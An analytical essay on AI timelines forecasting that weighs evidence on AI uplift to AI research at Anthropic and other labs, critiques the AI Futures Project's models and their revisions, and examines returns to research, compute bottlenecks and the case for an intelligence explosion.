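If progress now came mainly from AI uplift, the companies with the best internal models should be extending their lead over the rest. For a while that seemed to be happening. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory, and Tadepalli had also dismissed it. Then two new Google models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, scored extremely well on benchmarks. Google's own data on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli concludes that a company can reach the frontier without a large uplift.

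This is reasonable evidence, but it is only one case. Tadepalli recalls that six months earlier, people were comparing Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line, so the comparison made Google look further behind than it was. Tadepalli also admits that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may still be large. And a laboratory with a smaller uplift can catch up if it has more computing power. Catching up that way would support his view that compute matters a great deal, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic's uplift is small.

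### What people say and what trials show

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger speedups. In a LessWrong post, wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic document in which heavy users of one model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Staff later reported 4x for Mythos, then 12x in October's Slack polls. METR treats those polls, which people answered with emoji, as very loose evidence.

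In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt was already unconvinced by the 4x figure. He proposed a strict definition, "serial labor acceleration", under which an uplift of 4 means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could work four hours for every hour that passed. The speedup has to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed they were.

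People can honestly report a large number that is wrong in this sense. Tadepalli wrote his review of the METR report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full work week without AI, a fivefold speedup. But that was one short stretch of work that suited AI. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since someone who says "12x" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

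METR has raised similar doubts for months. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) published a broader survey in May, in which respondents reported that AI made them a median of 3 times faster but increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value if AI mostly helps with tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

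Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Many people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected the largest benefit were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once.

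METR decided that the new data were too unreliable to give a precise figure. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) still judged that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data show. The trial results went from a slowdown to a speedup in about a year. METR then largely lost the ability to measure the speedup, because AI had become too useful for developers to give up.

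The first trial also provides a rough check on people's memories. Respondents to the May survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But when METR timed developers in the earlier period, they took about 1.2 times as long with AI. If respondents overstated both figures by the same proportion, the 2 should be closer to 1.3, or 2 ÷ (1.3 × 1.2). This correction is crude because the survey and the trial covered different people, and the survey asked about value instead of time. It still suggests that a reported uplift of 12 could be several times too high.

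Counting output also avoids relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to correct for this. If coding and the rest of a researcher's job matter equally, eight times the code means 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the output. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and found an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone in all of them. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

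| Evidence | Date | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial with open-source developers | February–June 2025 | About 0.8 (a slowdown) |
| METR's survey, value of work | Published May 2026 | 1.4–2 |
| Kwa's inference from Anthropic's code | April–June 2026 | Above 2 |
| Tadepalli's inference from OpenAI's trade-offs | November 2026 | About 1.3, compared with GPT-5.2 |
| Cotra's inference from Anthropic's pace | November 2026 | About 10 |
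| Slack polls of Anthropic's staff | October 2026 | 12 |

Cotra's 10 and the polls' 12 are far above everything else in the table, although they look like independent confirmation of each other. The other rows mostly cover earlier models or other companies, so they can't rule out a recent surge at Anthropic. An uplift of about 3 to 5 would fit more of the evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, and with some extra compute for experiments, that uplift could explain most or all of a pace of 1.9. It would also be a very large effect, though well below what the staff report.

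Arvind Narayanan rejects the inference that faster individual work means faster collective progress. In a note on Anthropic's data, he says that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive for decades while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. OpenAI made a milder version of this point in September, saying that its overall progress would probably not grow as fast as the amount of code it writes or the number of experiments it runs. The argument is strong against treating eight times the code as eight times the progress. It is weaker against METR's main estimate, which is based on the finished models' scores rather than on how busy the researchers were. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores measure a narrow kind of progress,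 and METR is unsure how far its finding extends beyond well-specified tasks.

### The numbers that would settle it

Anthropic already has data that could resolve much of the dispute, and the most useful is how much compute it used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024. If that compute stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main explanation is wrong and the uplift must be large. If it grew to two or three times the trend, METR's 80% is probably too high. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. To test Tadepalli's explanation, outsiders would also need figures for earlier periods, with experiments listed separately from final training runs.

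Publishing the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would help almost as much. METR saw these estimates but could not share them, and Cotra had to infer from the overall pace that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast.

Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question twice, once with no AI as the alternative and once with the models they had in October 2025. Their answers would separate the total uplift from the recent increase. Success rates on real internal tasks, which Naam wants every company to publish, would show whether Anthropic's agents are good enough to make a tenfold uplift believable. It would be even better to run a small experiment that randomly assigns some teams to last year's models for a month and compares their results with those of the other teams, though METR's experience suggests that the researchers would object.

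Without any of this, the next few models will provide a slower test. If a one-off jump or a single shift of compute into experiments explains much of the acceleration, the AECI should fall back towards 15 points a year. If AI labour explains most of it, the index should keep rising by 29 points a year or more, because each new model would speed up the researchers further. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic rather than wait.

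## Turn the evidence into a date

To turn an estimate of uplift into a date, a forecaster also has to decide how fast uplift is growing and how large it must become. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model with just these three inputs. It forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive:

months to AC = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is today's coding uplift, U_AC is the uplift at which a company would have an AC, and D is the number of months uplift minus 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the speed that AI adds.

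Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The added speed, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from August 2026 and uses the same target.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
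| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | Spring 2027 |
| 1.3 | 5 months | 6.0 | 30 months | Early 2029 |

The second row is for readers who accept what Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, where the geometric mean of their answers was 4. The third row is for readers who think AI was only beginning to help. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with developers, as roughly the lowest believable figure.

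The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the added speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

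These two figures are weak evidence. The 1.25 was the median answer from a group chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the first figure. If the true uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the added speed would have grown only sixfold, and the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months.

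The choice of target affects the date less. In the group's full model, the uplift at AC is 32, and using that figure instead of 20 delays Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where nobody knows whether the target is a month or a century.

The evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR's trials fits a present uplift of about 3 to 5 at Anthropic. With November 2026 as the starting point, the formula gives a date for an AC between July 2027 (uplift of 5, doubling every 3.5 months) and March 2028 (uplift of 3, doubling every 5 months). A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would come later.

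### The full model

The AI Futures Project released a much larger model in December 2025 and has revised it several times. It simulates a company that uses researchers and experiment compute to produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, together with more training compute, raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the research. That extra labour then contributes to the next round of improvements.

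The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. The third covers what happens next, which may or may not be an intelligence explosion.

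The group runs the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range that one of the forecasters has chosen. Growth in computing power and staff slows around the end of the decade in every run, so runs that don't reach AC by then often take many more years. Each forecaster then adjusts the results by hand. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

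The model also has to know how much effective compute an AC requires. Until August the group estimated this only from time horizons. It now uses three "anchors", and each forecaster decides how much weight to give them:

- **Coding uplift**, which gets the most weight. The forecasters estimate today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model works out when AI could do all the coding.
- **Revenue.** The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC.
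- **Time horizon.** The forecasters extend METR's trend to the length of task they think an AC would need to handle.

The revenue anchor needs the most guesswork. The index was rising by 15 points a year in August, so the historical relationship would mean tenfold revenue growth every year. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold instead. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers, and neither is a good indicator of whether AI can replace programmers.

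### Nineteen months of changing dates

The dates below are medians, except where the table gives a probability. The April 2025 figures for coding refer to the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, a slightly more demanding milestone than an AC. They come from what the forecasters later wrote in the AI Futures Project's posts and replies to readers.

| Forecast made | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | Later milestones |
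|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | TED-AI: 2028 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | TED-AI: December 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | TED-AI: about 18 months sooner than in December |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | January 2030 | SAR: end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | No later than SAR | No later than SAR | SAR: probably in 2027; TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

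The delay in December 2025 came mostly from changes to the model. With Lifland's middle settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
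| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | About 1 year |

The two-year item corrected a serious mistake. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate.

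Events played a larger part in the April 2026 changes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AC more than a year earlier. METR had released its new task suite, and new models had continued the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by six months. So even this revision depended partly on a new opinion about what an AC would need.

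The August update changed the methods a great deal but barely moved the dates. It also fixed an omission in the model's later stages, which had let companies benefit from new algorithms without taking time to train new AI systems. The fix made very fast takeoffs less likely. The next revision, less than three months later, was by far the fastest.

### The November update

In November Lifland and colleagues started from the 1.7-fold speedup due to AI that METR's report on Anthropic implied, and estimated in several ways when a SAR would arrive:

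| Method | SAR arrives | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Steady growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The overall speedup, with or without staff reports |
| Growth in the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | Anthropic's record of its own work |
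| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that AI can keep accelerating without more chips |
| Exponential growth in reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Anthropic staff's reports |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the July date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, and the December date comes from accepting the staff's own account of how their uplift grew.

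A simplified example shows why the full model gives an earlier date than steady growth in taste would. The model measures taste in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit for distance from the average. In the model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). Suppose the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median researcher, and AI matched the median in September 2026. AI then needs one year of progress at the 2025 pace to match the best researcher. At 1.7 times that pace, this takes seven months, so AI catches up in April 2027. If AI started one standard deviation below the median, it would catch up around the end of June 2027.

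The runs that match METR's estimate usually start with better taste than the simple extrapolation assumes, and AI speeds up research further as the runs progress. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the matching runs.

The group also ran a simulation of *AI 2027*, in which the scenario reached a 1.7-fold speedup in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. The five-month lead over the scenario therefore depends on METR's largely redacted case for AI's share of the acceleration.

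The group acknowledged that its own model had done badly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a firm conclusion.

When a measurement looks this unlikely, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone fully believed the August model and gave a speedup of 1.7 or more a 4% chance. If METR's findings are five times as likely with such a speedup as without one, that probability should rise to 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or 17%. It would reach 50% only if the findings were 24 times as likely. METR's evidence can hardly be that strong, since METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were only 1.3.

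The forecasters evidently decided that the August model was too slow, which is reasonable after METR's report. But that decision weakens the February 2027 date, because it comes from the same model with the same settings. Fewer than one in 25 of the model's runs had a speedup that large, and the new median is based only on those runs. If the model was wrong because it left something out, those runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons and poorly predict what comes next. The simpler methods avoid this problem, and most give dates in the second half of 2027 or later.

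### The curve behind the first forecast

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the coding forecast behind *AI 2027* and thought its basic structure was unsound. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that time horizons would grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In that case, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

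The starting horizon doesn't affect that limit. If AI in 2025 could complete only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would be 36 doublings further behind. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, it would need more than 13 years to make up the difference, but on the superexponential curve it would still reach an infinite horizon within 45 months.

Another critic ran the full simulation from this absurd starting point, with AI that can do almost nothing. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still around 2026. The forecasters replied that eight years was a large shift in the median, and that early dates remained the most likely because they expected progress to slow after about 2029. They were right about the median, but a model that starts with such weak AI and still puts the most likely date within two years has something wrong with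 it.

titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% reduction and the 15-minute starting point instead of giving them ranges. The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model, and they had offered little evidence for it. They did vary it in a later version. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results, and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding the mistakes.

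They kept the superexponential curve itself. They mainly argue that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually go to infinity. A physicist who commented on an AI Futures Project post disagreed, arguing that a software engineer might spend ten years of a career actually writing software, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Its horizon could keep growing exponentially without becoming infinite, just as chess programs kept improving long after they beat every human player.

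Kokotajlo called it reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower target, and said users can choose those settings in the new model. In December 2025, changing only the curve from superexponential to exponential delayed his date for AC by five years, to 2034. If horizons also doubled every four months, as they had recently, the date became 2030.

titotal was right that the first model was badly built, and its developers later found further mistakes. But the largest correction in December lowered the estimated speedup from AI before full automation, and if METR's report is right, that speedup has been much larger than the corrected model predicted. The first model may turn out to have given a better date, even though the reasoning behind it was faulty.

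### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Thomas Kwa of METR found a similar weakness in the December model. One of its 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) that changing this parameter alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine its value and recommended more direct measures, such as uplift. Six months later, the AI Futures Project made uplift its main anchor, which answers much of this criticism.

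Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its central equation gives f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly progress turns into automation. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. People do the remaining share of the tasks, 1 − f, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). If AI does half of the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the rest, and if it does 99%, 100 times as much.

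The following rough calculation uses Kwa's assumptions but ignores the effect of automation on later progress. In January 2026 algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks at that point, within Kwa's range of 25–50%. The date when it can do 99% depends mainly on v:

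| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fast) | About 1,800-fold | Late 2028 |
| 2.85 (middle) | About 1.5 million-fold | Mid-2031 |
| 4.2 (slow) | About 1.3 billion-fold | Early 2034 |

The median date in Kwa's full simulation is in 2032. This differs from the calculation's result because, in the simulation, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, better algorithms become harder to find, and automation speeds up the search for them.

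Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions: AI never automates everything, it develops no separate superhuman taste, and its time horizon does not grow superexponentially. In most of his simulations, AI still becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict SARs before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The model is therefore evidence against 2027 as the expected date, but it offers little support for expecting human-level AI as late as the second half of the century.

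It also predates the November evidence. If effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, as Anthropic's benchmark scores did after October 2025, the middle row of the table would move from mid-2031 to the end of 2028. METR's findings would thus move even a cautious model's date more than two years earlier, though not to 2027.

The November forecast is also sensitive to how fast AI research taste improves. ronbodkin built a version that divides research taste into two skills: choosing ideas that still work in a large training run, and recognising whether a better test score means that the AI is more useful. Companies can train the first skill by checking the results of large runs, but the second is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but in February 2029 if the second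 improves by only half a standard deviation.

ronbodkin has no measurement that supports the half, just as the forecasters have no measurement that shows the second skill improving as fast as the first. The models' weak results on open-ended research suggest that judgment does lag behind, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### How much agreement is worth

In August, Kokotajlo was "struck" that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave about the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. He also found support in the group's grading of *AI 2027*. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

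Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. These three methods use the same projections of computing power and staff, and one person chose the inputs for all of them, already knowing roughly when he expected an AC. The AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs for uplift. The three anchors also partly measure the same event, the sudden success of coding agents in 2026, which made programmers faster, brought in revenue and lengthened time horizons.

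Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of 12 / √3, or about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 12 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3], or about 11 months, so averaging the three methods is hardly better than using one.

The November methods overlap even more, because most of them use data from Anthropic. If the company's scores overstate its progress, or its extra speed came from a one-time shift of compute into experiments, several of the dates in the table will be too early for the same reason. The dates also vary widely, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The latest is based on Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed, even though those reports are probably exaggerated. Lifland and colleagues think this method may still give too late a date, because it assumes uplift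 will grow only exponentially.

### What the revisions imply

Revisions alone are no reason to distrust a forecaster, because one who never changes a date is ignoring new evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that continued fast growth in time horizons would bring his date forward, as would revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026. He also wanted better data on coding uplift. His revisions since then have mostly followed those measures.

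Tadepalli considers people's reactions to the METR report suspiciously one-sided. That may be true of others, but the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, and moving them later in December 2025 was unwelcome publicity for a group known for the year 2027. In that update, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the events of *AI 2027* would take only a year or two longer than in the story, but he deferred to the model because he thought it was probably right.

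The size of the latest change is more worrying. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at probability p should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027, so his chance of a SAR by the end of that year was probably no more than 15%. The squared changes in his SAR forecast should then have totalled about 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.13, on average. By November he gave more than 50%. The square of that change is at least 0.35², or 0.12, so a single revision was nearly as large as the total expected before the question was settled.

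This can happen to a good forecaster, because the rule holds only on average and METR's report was real news. But it is more likely if the August forecast was too confident or the November one moved too far. Someone who had averaged Kokotajlo's dates for AC since April 2025, instead of adopting each new one, would have expected AC in 2028.

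## Test the step from automated research to superintelligence

If a company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, superintelligence would still be a step away. METR's report on Anthropic, which brought many forecasts forward, is no evidence about that step. Tadepalli points out that METR studied how AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt that automated research would soon produce AI better than experts at everything. Anyone who expected progress to level off before then can accept all of METR's findings without changing their mind.

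The step from automated research to superintelligence could fail because the feedback loop weakens as ideas get harder to find or chips run short. It could also fail because the loop produces AI that is superb at AI research and other work a computer can check, but mediocre at other tasks.

### A model of the loop

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

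dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k

A is the quality of AI software, measured, for example, by how much work it does per unit of computing power, and R is research effort. The exponent k measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives, apart from a constant:

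growth rate of A = A^(k−b)

Progress accelerates as the software improves if k exceeds b, and slows down if k is smaller than b, even though AI is doing all the research. If b = 1 and k = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If k is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, the next one takes a quarter as long as the first did when k = 1.2, and four times as long when k = 0.8.

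A fixed supply of chips for experiments weakens the loop. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour grows with A but compute stays the same, R grows only with A^0.55, and progress accelerates only if 0.55 × k exceeds b. With k = 1.2, progress would accelerate without this limit, but with it the product is only 0.66, so each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the last.

### The first year

For a forecast about 2027, the loop's initial speed matters more than whether it accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a recent estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The table shows how many doublings the model gives in the first year of full automation, with b = 1 and no shortage of chips. The last column is for the case where handing the research over to AI has already made progress five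 times as fast.

| k | Starting at today's pace | Starting five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | Infinite after 7 months |

The infinite result only shows that the model has stopped being realistic. The top row (k = 0.8) is more informative. Progress slows from the first day and never explodes, yet a fast start still produces about three years of software progress in one year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a relationship in which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight doublings would add about 36 points, roughly what the best models have gained in two and a half years.

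Nobody knows how many doublings separate a SAR from superintelligence. But even disproving an intelligence explosion would not rule out very rapid change. The economics blogger Noah Smith suggests in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that an intelligence explosion may be the wrong frame for the debate about AI safety.

Progress might start fast because the AI workforce would be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers a leading company employs. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no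 more to run than today's models.

### What the returns to research are

The ratio k/b is called the "returns to research", or r, and an explosion needs r to be above 1. Researchers can estimate it from the past. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

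Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural log units) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the first log growth rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. He also collected earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and co-authors, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Tom Davidson with Thomas Houlden.

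| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

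Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Using Tadepalli's figure for staff, r would be about 0.75 if efficiency rose 1.9-fold a year (the low estimate for training efficiency) and about 2.1 if it rose sixfold.

Chan and colleagues describe reasons the estimates could be too high or too low. Companies' computing power grew along with their staff, so some of the progress these studies attribute to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a period when chips are scarce. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers, a poor guide to research effort inside secretive companies.

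Another flaw in the standard model is that it treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, in the model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two conditions. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough, which supplies more AI researchers. It also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks will delay everything else.

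He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations also leave out any shortage of chips for experiments and training, which would lower the figure.

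### Davidson's case for a fast takeoff

Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, has argued for years that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. A new chip takes years to reach data centres because companies have to design it, manufacture it and build the centres, but a better AI model can start work on its successor almost at once. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as computers help engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the thinking, whereas software could eventually do all of it in AI research.

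In work with Daniel Eth, Davidson put r between 1 and 4. He is also one of Chan's co-authors, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives k = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

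By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

Seventeen months is longer than the takeoff in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence follows about three months after a superhuman AI researcher. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research. A fivefold speedup would cut the 17 months to about three and a half. Superintelligence by the end of 2027 therefore requires an early SAR and a large initial speedup, even with these fairly favourable values of k and b.

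### Not enough chips

Erdil's disagreement with Davidson and Kokotajlo is mainly about chips. Experiments use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are enough. But if an idea has to be tested at 1% of the size of the final training run before anyone can trust it, the test will use 1% as many chips as that run, however efficient the algorithms become. A company with a fixed number of chips could not run more of these tests than before.

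In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In their main model the two were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In a second model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, they were almost perfect complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The choice of model matters a lot, because a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 45-fold under Greenblatt's formula (1,000^0.55) but hardly at all if labour and compute were perfect complements.

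Whitfill and Wu had too little data, especially on research compute and wages, to tell which model was right. Some evidence supports the pessimistic one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that many improvements need large models to work. But they add that companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and could have found others if chips had been scarce.

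AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by predicting results better or choosing ideas that need little compute to test. Nobody expects the number of chips to stay fixed during 2027, either. Erdil's objection is therefore strong against a sudden explosion on existing hardware, but weaker against a few years of progress compressed into one. That may be why he and Kokotajlo agreed in Patel's debate that their probabilities are not hugely different.

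### Training takes time

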